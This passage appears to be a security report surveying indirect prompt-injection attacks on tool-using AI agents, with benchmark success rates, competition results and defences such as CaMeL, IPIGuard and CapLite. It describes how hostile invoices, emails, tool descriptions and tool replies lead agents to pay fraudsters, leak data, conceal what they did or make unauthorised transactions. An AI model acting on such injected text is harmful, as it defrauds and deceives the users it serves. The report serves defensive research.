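Neither benchmark requires the attack to stay hidden from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that requirement to most of its 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant reads a marketing email written by an attacker, who wants the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks the tool calls, and a language model scores how well the assistant's reply conceals what happened. In the invoice example, a concealed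 attack would make the agent pay the fraudster and tell the user that the supplier has been paid.

Attacks that must also stay hidden from the user succeed less often. Those that do succeed are more harmful, because users often read only the final answer and won't know that anything needs correcting.

### Attacks through malicious tools

Attacks in MCP Security Bench had an average success rate of 40.35 per cent across ten models and twelve types of attack. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark's roughly 2,000 cases from 65 user tasks, 304 working tools, 405 malicious tools made by altering working ones, and six attacker goals, such as stopping a process or changing a file. The benchmark actually runs the tools, and a program then checks the workspace to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

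The next table gives the five types that use a single method.

| Where the attack is | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parameter the tool doesn't need | 76.50% | 36.25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 98.75% (GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B) |
| A tool's reply, posing as the user | 45.69% | 0.33% (GPT-5) | 91.80% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| A tool's reply, posing as an error message | 39.21% | 1.31% (GPT-5) | 85.25% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
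| The tool's description | 20.21% | 0.00% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 66.89% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Content that an honest tool retrieves | 20.00% | 0.00% (five models) | 75.00% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a malicious tool's reply, but it followed those in a tool's description in 48.85 per cent of cases.

The type of attack with the highest success rate may also be the least harmful. In the paper's example, the malicious tool has a parameter for the language model's name, and an agent that fills it in reveals only which model it runs on. The benchmark counts this as one success, the same as stopping a process on the user's computer. Without the three types that rely on such a parameter, the average success rate falls to 34.6 per cent. But the same method can steal much more than a model's name, since the calculators used it to collect private files and conversations.

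The hostile invoice belongs in the last row because the attacker controls only the content, not the file reader. Every rate for this type is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests that there were only about 20 cases. One more success would then raise a model's rate by 5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, since carrying out an attack also takes skill with tools. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this pattern, as it completed the most tasks and had the highest attack success rate. GPT-5 is an exception because it completed nearly as many tasks but had an attack success rate of 37 per cent, well below average for a model of that skill. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness in a later group of models.

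### Attacks in the results of a tool

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who provides an online service that the agent calls. It tested 200 partly completed tasks, with the attacker's text placed in the last tool result. The attacker wanted to steal the user's data, replace the task, or change what the agent told the user. The table compares attack success rates for a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

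| Models | Steal data | Replace the task | Change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o | 81.5% → 86.0% | 9.5% → 26.0% | 21.8% → 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 72B | 93.7% → 77.8% | 40.5% → 16.0% | 28.3% → 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 37.0% → 31.5% | 9.7% → 16.2% |
| InternLM2.5, 7B → 20B | 85.2% → 82.3% | 51.2% → 26.7% | 7.2% → 9.5% |

The larger open models resisted the first two attacks better but changed their answers more often under the third. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the third attack's text resembles an ordinary request, which larger models are better at following. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini to all three attacks.

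Stealing data barely affected the agent's performance on the user's task. GPT-4o completed 73.1 per cent of tasks under this attack and 75.5 per cent without it. The attack succeeded in 86.0 per cent of cases, and a user who judged the agent by its work would rarely have noticed. GPT-4o-mini classified attacks as successful or not, so the success rates are less certain than those from a program that inspects the outcome. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

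In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026) tested four small open models on 172 requests, each requiring one correct tool call. The attacker always tried to make the model call the same malicious function. Injecting text into the user's request succeeded in 94 per cent of cases with Qwen3 8B, 58 per cent with Llama 3.2 3B, 56 per cent with Granite 3.2 8B, and never with Granite 3.3 8B. Injecting text into the tools' descriptions instead succeeded in 95 per cent of cases with Qwen3, 23 per cent with Llama 3.2, 12 per cent with Granite 3.2 and 51 per cent with Granite 3.3. Granite 3.3 was therefore the most robust model against injection through the request but the second most vulnerable to injection through tool descriptions.

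The first of these attacks is a direct injection, so its success rates don't apply to attacks through a hostile document. Unusually, the models could also read each tool's code. Qwen3 called the malicious function almost every time, even though its code contained a command to delete a database table. A third attack, which placed text in the code as well as the descriptions, succeeded in 74 per cent of cases with Qwen3 and at most 2 per cent with the other three models. Those three still chose the right tool at least as often as they had without an attack, so lack of skill can't explain their resistance.

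### A public competition

The fixed attacks in these studies may be much weaker than those of a person who can try again. For three weeks, the security company Gray Swan let the public attack 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute co-sponsored the competition and helped design its 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios gave the agent tools for areas such as finance and online shopping, 15 involved coding, and 8 had the agent operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

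According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made 271,588 prompt injection attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept growing in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of working attacks.

Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8 per cent succeeded. That is four times the success rate per attempt.

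Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew the exact tool call they needed, which a supplier normally wouldn't. But the 3.2 per cent success rate per attempt also counts beginners' efforts and abandoned drafts. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and their success rates may have been far higher than average. The figure could therefore be too low for an expert who knows the target well.

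Many of the 8,648 successes may also be versions of the same attack, so they may reflect far fewer distinct weaknesses. The organisers removed exact duplicates by comparing hashes of the texts, but this doesn't catch copies that differ by a single character. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger set of successful injections can contain one attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues found that some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

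### The newest figures for frontier models

Developers publish the results of injection tests in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection in its agent safety evaluation. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own tests and from 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions of early 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average success rate of 3.77 per cent in the internal tests of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

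| Model | Test | Published by | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | Anthropic | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Anthropic | Not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | OpenAI | Not given | 27.0% |
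| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | OpenAI | Not given | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's internal indirect attacks | OpenAI | 3.77% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal indirect attacks | OpenAI | 0.21% | Not given |

Prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time in Anthropic's results and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's. Both companies list the same model name and number of attempts, so the attacks, settings or safeguards must have differed. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in Anthropic's results therefore can't be reliably compared with Astra's 8.5 per cent in OpenAI's. If OpenAI's test raised every model's rate by the same proportion, Astra's rate on Anthropic's test would be about 6.3 per cent (8.5 × 20/27), still higher than Opus 5's, but nobody has shown that the proportion is the same for every model.

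OpenAI's internal figures need caution for a different reason: they measure how well a model resists the kind of attacker it has trained against. The attacks in the internal test come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to find injections. During that training, GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their task. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it releases, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

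That practice helps against known methods. An attack that GPT-Red discovered succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1, but succeeds less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them. Gray Swan's attacks are a more independent test, though not a fully independent one, because the competition's organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models.

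Safeguards around a model can change the attack success rate even more than a new model does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, but that limit doesn't apply to attackers who look for the weakest task.

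### From one attempt to many

A supplier can send a new invoice every week, and a fraudster can send thousands of emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 per cent, the chance is 14 per cent over 15 attempts and 63 per cent over 100:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

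Real attempts aren't independent. The next table compares the formula with Gray Swan's results for up to 100 attempts, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | Measured | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate grows more slowly because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has succeeded in only 43 per cent of them:

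½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.43

The formula overestimates when it uses the average p, whenever p varies between scenarios and the attempts on each are independent. The effect is smaller for Opus 5, where the formula gives about 3 per cent over 15 attempts and the measured figure is 2.0 per cent.

An attacker who learns from failures can have the opposite effect, because p then rises from one attempt to the next. In a replica of the public competition, GPT-Red eventually succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, none of which it had trained on, whereas people succeeded in only a small share. The 84 per cent is a rate per scenario after repeated attempts, so it can't be compared with the competition's rates per attempt.

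Several of these differences affect a comparison of Astra's results. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 0.21 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success about 3 per cent of the time, while Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5 per cent. The outside attacks may be better, or the scenarios harder to defend. Results also depend on how the attacks are selected. For the benchmark that followed the first competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine attacks per model and scenario from those that had already succeeded, so a randomly chosen attempt from the competition would be much weaker. Similarly, 0.5 per cent of competition attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 4.7 per cent of Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks.

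The ranking of models can also change with the number of turns an attacker has. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests in which attackers tried to talk 15 models out of their refusals. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18 per cent with a single prompt to 73 per cent when attackers could continue the conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest, about 8 per cent, in longer conversations. The tests did not involve agents reading hostile documents, but an agent that processes one supplier's emails for months also gives that supplier many turns.

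### Do tools make injection more likely?

These benchmarks measure how often agents with tools fail, but none tests the same model on the same task with and without tools, so they can't show whether a calculator or a payment service made failure more likely. A few results compare different numbers or kinds of tools, but other conditions change at the same time.

Two kinds of attack in MCP Security Bench succeeded less often when the agent could also choose an honest tool. A false error message succeeded in 39.21 per cent of cases when the malicious tool was the only one for the job. When an honest tool was also available, the rate was 14.62 per cent if the malicious tool had a similar name and 30.38 per cent if it had a promotional description. For the unnecessary parameter, the rate fell from 76.50 to 42.50 per cent when an honest tool was available alongside a promoted malicious one. The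 rates were probably lower because agents sometimes chose the honest tool and never received the attack. These attack types used different sets of cases, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it agrees with *ContextLeak*, in which more rival tools also weakened the attack.

Adding a legitimate calculator may therefore protect an agent from a malicious one, but not from a prompt injection in the invoice, because the model receives the invoice through the file reader regardless of which calculator it uses.

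The success rate seems to depend heavily on the kind of tool. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. An agent that works through a screen may see more text from outsiders and have more ways to act on it. But the two settings also differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the tools alone.

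A controlled test would have one model process the same set of invoices containing prompt injections without tools, then with a calculator, and finally with a calculator and a payment service. The experimenters would record wrong totals in all three conditions and wrong payments in the last. If the model followed the injected text equally often in each condition, the tools would have increased the harm a successful injection could do without making injections more likely to succeed.

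### The same failure with larger consequences

The attack success rate covers only one part of the risk. The average loss per task is

share of tasks attacked × attack success rate × loss per success

TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in ordinary use. That probability also depends on how often agents encounter injections, which no benchmark measures because the test designers insert the attacks themselves.

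Delegating to tools that take actions raises the loss from each successful injection. In an invented example, hostile text makes a model without tools give a wrong total for 10 per cent of hostile invoices, and each error costs 20 to correct, so the average loss per hostile invoice is 2. If an agent with a payment tool is deceived by only 1 per cent of the invoices but pays out 2,600 each time, its average loss is 26, thirteen times as much.

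OpenAI tested GPT-Red against an AI agent from Andon Labs that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. Help Net Security reports that, after practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50, stock an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A model without tools could at most have recommended these changes.

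Agents can also misuse their tools without a prompt injection. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions, easily confused files or contacts, and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 per cent of the relevant tests, and Astra in 6.8 per cent. When the models' instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4 and 4.3 per cent. The invoice assistant could also reduce its risk by asking before each payment, though this still depends on the model following the written policy.

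## What can fixed rules around a tool call guarantee?

An instruction to ask the user before each payment works only if the model follows it. Ordinary code in the host program can enforce the same rule, because every call the model proposes passes through the host, which can block it before it reaches the tool.

Qin and colleagues looked for robustness in the tools, but a payment service can't distinguish a call that pays the supplier from one that pays the fraudster. Code that decides whether a call may run can distinguish them if it has information the call doesn't contain, such as where the account number came from. Several recent defences work this way, and the strictest offer guarantees that hold no matter what text an attacker writes.

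### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one such defence, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on a pattern that Willison had proposed in 2023, in which one model plans without reading untrusted text and another reads untrusted text without having any tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to send an email. Paying an invoice works the same way:

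1. A *planning model* receives the user's request, "Pay the invoice in invoice.txt", but not the file. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. Where the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter calls a second, *quarantined* model. This model reads the invoice and returns a value, but it can't call tools, and the planning model never sees its answers.
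3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the system, describes a policy as a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their recorded sources and readers, and returns "allow" or "deny". The host can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy doesn't allow.

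The program for the invoice might look like this, where "ask_reader" calls the quarantined model:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.txt")
amounts = ask_reader("List the amounts due", invoice)
account = ask_reader("Find the account to pay", invoice)
total   = add(amounts)
pay(amount = total, account = account)
```

A calculator produced the total of 2,600, but the total still counts as coming from the invoice because correct arithmetic doesn't make the supplier's figures more trustworthy.

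Separating the models can also protect privacy. The quarantined model can be smaller than the planning model, because reading a document is easier than writing the program. If the quarantined model runs on the user's computer, the company that hosts the planning model never receives the invoice.

### Why a fixed sequence of calls isn't enough

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to send 1,000 to another account. An agent in the basic loop might obey and make a second payment. In CaMeL, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't make payments. Only one line of the program makes a payment, and the planning model wrote that line before the invoice was opened.

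A fraudster can redirect the payment by replacing the account number on the invoice, without adding a second payment. The program still reads the file, extracts the values, adds the amounts and pays as planned, but it pays the wrong account because it takes the account number from the invoice. The CaMeL team identified this weakness in Willison's original pattern and added policies to deal with it.

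A suitable policy for the payment service might be

allow pay(amount, account) if sources(account) ⊆ {user's request, payee record} and amount ≤ 5,000

The sign ⊆ means the account number may come only from the listed sources. The payee record is again the bank's protected list, and the limit of 5,000 is invented. Under this policy the program above can't pay anyone without approval, because its account number comes from the invoice.

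A better program would look up the account in the payee record. If the user named the supplier in the request, the lookup uses only trusted data, and the payment goes through. If the user said only "Pay this invoice", the program has to take the supplier's name from the invoice, so the invoice counts as a source of the account it finds. A developer could relax the policy to accept any account in the record, however the program found it. At worst, the fraudster could then redirect the payment to another of the user's existing payees.

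| What a hostile invoice tries to cause | Fixed sequence of calls only | Fixed sequence and payment policy |
|---|---|---|
| A second payment | Blocked | Blocked |
| The planned payment to the fraudster's account | Possible | Blocked |
| A higher amount | Possible | Possible up to the limit |
| A false statement in the answer to the user | Possible | Possible |

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) provides evidence that a defence needs both to fix calls in advance and to check their arguments. Before the agent reads any tool result, the system fixes all calls that change something. It then allows such a call only if arguments such as the recipient, account and amount exactly match values in the user's request. On eight open models, none of 7,432 attacks from AgentDojo succeeded. Without the argument check, 106 succeeded. With the check in place but the planner allowed to add calls after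 reading tool results, 53 succeeded, because some attacks used only values that the user had mentioned.

### The guarantee and its conditions

CaMeL guarantees two things for every text that an attacker might place in a document:

1. Every tool call that runs comes from a line of the program, which the planning model wrote without seeing that text.
2. Every tool call that runs satisfies the policy, given the recorded sources and readers of its arguments.

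The attacker's text can still influence which lines run and how often, because programs can contain branches and loops. If a user asks the agent to pay every unpaid invoice in a folder, anyone who can add an invoice to the folder can add a payment. The policy on accounts is then the only protection against a false invoice.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter being correct, every source having the right label, and the policy expressing what the user wants. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that makes the same assumptions as CaMeL. The paper states that the user, the planning model and the tools must be trustworthy, and it explicitly excludes attacks through tool descriptions. A calculator with a hostile description, like the one that redirected Cursor's emails, would therefore fall outside the guarantee.

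The guarantee also does not cover whether the program does what the user asked, whether the quarantined model extracts the right amounts, or whether the task gets done, since a system that blocks every call would satisfy both statements.

### IPIGuard: a graph of planned calls

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also separates planning from reading, but doesn't record where values come from. Before the agent reads any outside content, the model draws up a graph of tool calls, with an arrow wherever one call needs another's result. It marks arguments it can't know yet as unknown. For a request to pay a bill, the graph would contain a call that reads the file and then a payment with an unknown amount and recipient. The agent works through the graph in order and fills in the missing values as it goes.

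A rigid plan would fail whenever one document refers to another, so the agent may add calls that only read, but not calls that change anything.

An and colleagues recognised that an attack can still succeed through a tool already in the plan. In their example, a bill for 98.70 contains an instruction to send 1,000 to another account. The system lets the model respond with a fake payment, which does nothing but reports success. The model then treats the instruction as dealt with and fills in the real payment with the amount and account on the bill.

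On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the most effective of four fixed attacks succeeded in 27.2 per cent of cases without a defence and 0.6 per cent with IPIGuard. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 68.0 to 67.0 per cent, and the agent used more than twice as many input tokens. A version of IPIGuard without the extra reading calls completed only 51.6 per cent of ordinary tasks.

The fake payment helps only if the model detects an instruction, and a replaced account number contains none. This may explain IPIGuard's poor results on FactAuthBench, whose attacks plant values rather than instructions. Someone who tampers with an invoice can also be fairly sure that the user will want it paid, which weakens An and colleagues' argument that attacks on planned tools are less feasible because an attacker can't easily predict what a user will ask for.

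A tool that only fetches web pages can also leak information, because the address it requests can contain private data. Xu and colleagues tested an attack of this type on eight models. It succeeded in 85 of 168 cases with no defence, in 69 with IPIGuard, and in none with CaMeL or CapLite. CapLite checks the destination of every read as well as the arguments of calls that change something.

### Labels and human approval

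Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, use *information-flow control*, a method from conventional computer security. Each piece of data has a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a value derived from several others is trusted only if all of them are:

T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U,  U ⊔ U = U

The sign ⊔ stands for combining two labels. A second set of labels records who may read the data. Two policies cover most tools. A call with consequences, such as a payment, is allowed only if the decision to make it was based on trusted data and its important arguments have trusted values. A call that sends data out is allowed if every recipient may already read that data. The assistant could send a confidential invoice to the user's accountant if the labels list the accountant as a reader, but not to an address that an attacker supplied.

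They start from FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system that hides untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner may open a variable and read the text. Once it does, the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the user has to approve each later call that has consequences.

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it sometimes opens variables unnecessarily and triggers avoidable approvals. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an agent whose planner gets both the labels and the policies. The planner has to justify each variable before opening it. It can also ask the user to *endorse* the contents, which makes them trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten calls.

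However, an endorsement covers everything in the email, including an eleventh job that an attacker has added. Separate approvals would at least have shown the user the fraudulent payment. But people who face constant approval requests tend to stop reading them, so ten requests may protect the user less than one read carefully.

Kolluri and colleagues measured completed tasks and approvals on AgentDojo without attacks, assuming the user approves every request. In the next table, the basic agent asks for approval before every call that has consequences. The last column is the average number of approvals over the whole set of tasks, counting only completed ones.

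| Model | Agent | Completed, approvals allowed | Completed without approval | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5% | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 69.8% | 59.1% | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
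| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks without any approval as the basic agent did with approvals. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so PRUDENTIA's 7.3 approvals come to about one for every eleven completed tasks, compared with roughly three for every four with the basic agent. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES and needed three times as many approvals. The method evidently depends on a planner that can use the extra information well. FIDES's approval count with GPT-4o is also low partly because it completed fewer tasks overall, and failed tasks don't add to the count.

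Planning around the policies uses many more tokens. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, the estimated average cost was 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost, which is already tiny compared with a misdirected payment of 2,600.

PRUDENTIA's evaluation on AgentDojo did not measure attack success. The rate was assumed to be zero because the policies stop every unapproved call and people were assumed to refuse any call an attacker had caused. The evaluation did include attacks on WASP, a set of 84 test cases in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Across four OpenAI models, the attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 29 per cent of cases on GitLab and 36 to 61 per cent on Reddit. None succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed more tasks than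 the basic agent in seven of eight comparisons. But the user tasks in WASP only involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never has to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

### How many tasks the defences cost

Xu and colleagues tested several defences under the same conditions, with 15 open models and one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Thirteen of the models have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. In two of the defences, Progent and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the rules that code then enforces.

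| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.00% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

The agent completed fewer ordinary tasks under safer defences, with CapLite a slight exception. CaMeL stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks, and 17 of the 20 succeeded on one model, LFM2.5-2.6B. These cases don't contradict the guarantee, because a policy may permit a call that happens to serve an attacker. But with CaMeL, the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did undefended. Li and colleagues also found CaMeL significantly slower than filters or changes to the prompt.

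CaMeL can't act until the model writes a working program, which is hard for small models. One 8-billion-parameter model failed to produce a runnable program in 68 per cent of cases. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, argues that the loss should shrink as the best models get better at planning and writing code.

Xu and colleagues' results give that argument only mixed support. Among Google's Gemma models, CaMeL kept 49 per cent of the undefended agent's benign utility on the smallest and 66 per cent on the largest. Among the Qwen3 models, the share fell from 59 per cent on the smallest to 45 per cent on the largest. Larger models complete more tasks with CaMeL, but they also complete more without it. PRUDENTIA's results with GPT-5 are more encouraging, though that system can read untrusted text when necessary.

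Kolluri and colleagues object that studies usually compare a defended agent that works alone with an undefended agent whose every call runs unchecked. Many real products instead pause for human approval before calls with consequences. With o3-mini, an agent that pauses completed 24.3 per cent of tasks without approval, and even simple labels raised that share to 35.5 per cent. This argument is convincing for products that would otherwise ask for approval, but agents that users let act freely still complete fewer tasks with the policies added.

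### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which sources may set which arguments for every tool, and keep those rules up to date. The CaMeL team acknowledges this burden. Willison is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, since he still finds such rules hard to work through after two decades in the field. The small sandboxes that Adam and colleagues propose for individual tools have the same problem, because they also assume that a policy already exists.

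Having the agent's model write the policy saves people from writing it by hand, but much of the protection is lost. Under Progent, the model writes rules from the user's request and updates them as it works. Xu and colleagues found that these rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models they tested and blocked between 25 and 77 per cent of the consequential calls that agents attempted under attack. Larger models in the same family let more attacks through because they were more likely to follow injected instructions.

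CapLite derives the policy from the tools' names, descriptions and schemas by fixed rules, so no one has to write a separate policy for each tool and no model is involved. It treats a tool as read-only if its name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "search", and as one that changes something if they begin with verbs such as "send" or "pay". For tools that change something, every argument needs a value from the user's request unless it is free text, a date or a choice from a fixed list.

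A language model independently labelled the same tools. Its labels matched the fixed rules for all 74 tools and for 57 of the 79 arguments of tools that change something. The fixed rules were stricter than the labels for 5 of the remaining arguments and looser for 17, mostly dates and times, so a hostile document could still change the date of a payment.

These rules are strict. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice without giving the account number, CapLite has to request confirmation, even if the supplier is in the payee record. But in a test where nobody answered these requests, they caused only 8 to 12 per cent of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks. Poor plans by the small models caused many more.

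### When the next step depends on a document

"Pay this invoice" at least specifies the action, but some requests don't. In *AutoDojo*, one user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. CaMeL's planning model can't write a program for this because it isn't allowed to read the list.

An and colleagues reply that users shouldn't make such requests. Once a user has told an agent to act on outside text, an attacker's instruction looks just like the rest of the list. This is a fair point about security, but giving an assistant a list of jobs is one of the more obvious ways to use it. In this case PRUDENTIA asks the user to endorse the list, which is reasonable if the user wrote it or has read it.

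Defences that look for suspicious text also struggle with such tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks from *AutoDojo* got past the filter PIGuard in 54.2 per cent of cases when the user had left the action open, and in 17.3 per cent when the user had specified everything. Under Progent and DRIFT, attack success stayed at or below 11 per cent for every type of task, partly because these defences permit only tools that read for many open requests. Such an agent can fetch the to-do list but can't do anything on it, so a low attack success rate on open requests may only mean that the agent took no action.

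### Wrong text can still reach the user

Policies apply to tool calls, so they may not stop an attack that only aims to make the user believe something false. In one AgentDojo scenario, a hotel review contains an instruction to include a particular sentence in the agent's answer. Xu and colleagues describe a run with Gemma-4-12B in which the agent repeated the sentence both without a defense and with Progent, IPIGuard or CapLite. Their attack success rates, including CapLite's rate of zero, leave out this type of attack because it involves no tool call that changes anything.

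An and colleagues also exclude such attacks, arguing that misleading text poses little practical risk if the agent takes no action. But the user might act on the text. If the invoice assistant reports a false account number, the user may type it into the bank's website, where policies on the agent's calls don't apply.

CaMeL did better in the same run because its planning model never received the review. That doesn't protect every answer. In the pattern CaMeL builds on, the planning model can have the system display the quarantined model's summary of an email without receiving the summary itself, but a hostile email can still influence that summary. Code can output simple results directly, such as a solver's verdict, but it can't summarise a review.

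Requests for approval have a similar weakness, since they may show the user values or text from the attacker. Kolluri and colleagues recommend displaying where the data came from and whether it is trusted. An attacker can't alter those labels, so a user who sees "account number: from the invoice, untrusted" has a reason to check the number.

### Guarantees and probabilities

Trained resistance and filters make success less likely. Their protection has the form

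P(attack succeeds) ≈ p, for attacks like those in the test

whereas a fixed rule has the form

for every text x: if a call violates the policy, it doesn't run

The first statement depends on which attacks the testers tried. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini in *AutoDojo*, but 28.0 per cent succeeded after the benchmark adapted them. Against another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent. Kolluri and colleagues cite work in which attackers always got past a combination of two training methods, and got past 12 other probabilistic defences with similar ease. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent.

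A fraudster can't defeat the second statement with better wording, because the account number will still come from the invoice however often they rewrite it. For such a rule, experiments mainly show whether the code behaves as designed. None of the 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded, but that would be weak evidence on its own, since they were all of the same fixed type. Xu and colleagues also recomputed the policy from the logs of 25,452 runs and found no call that had broken it.

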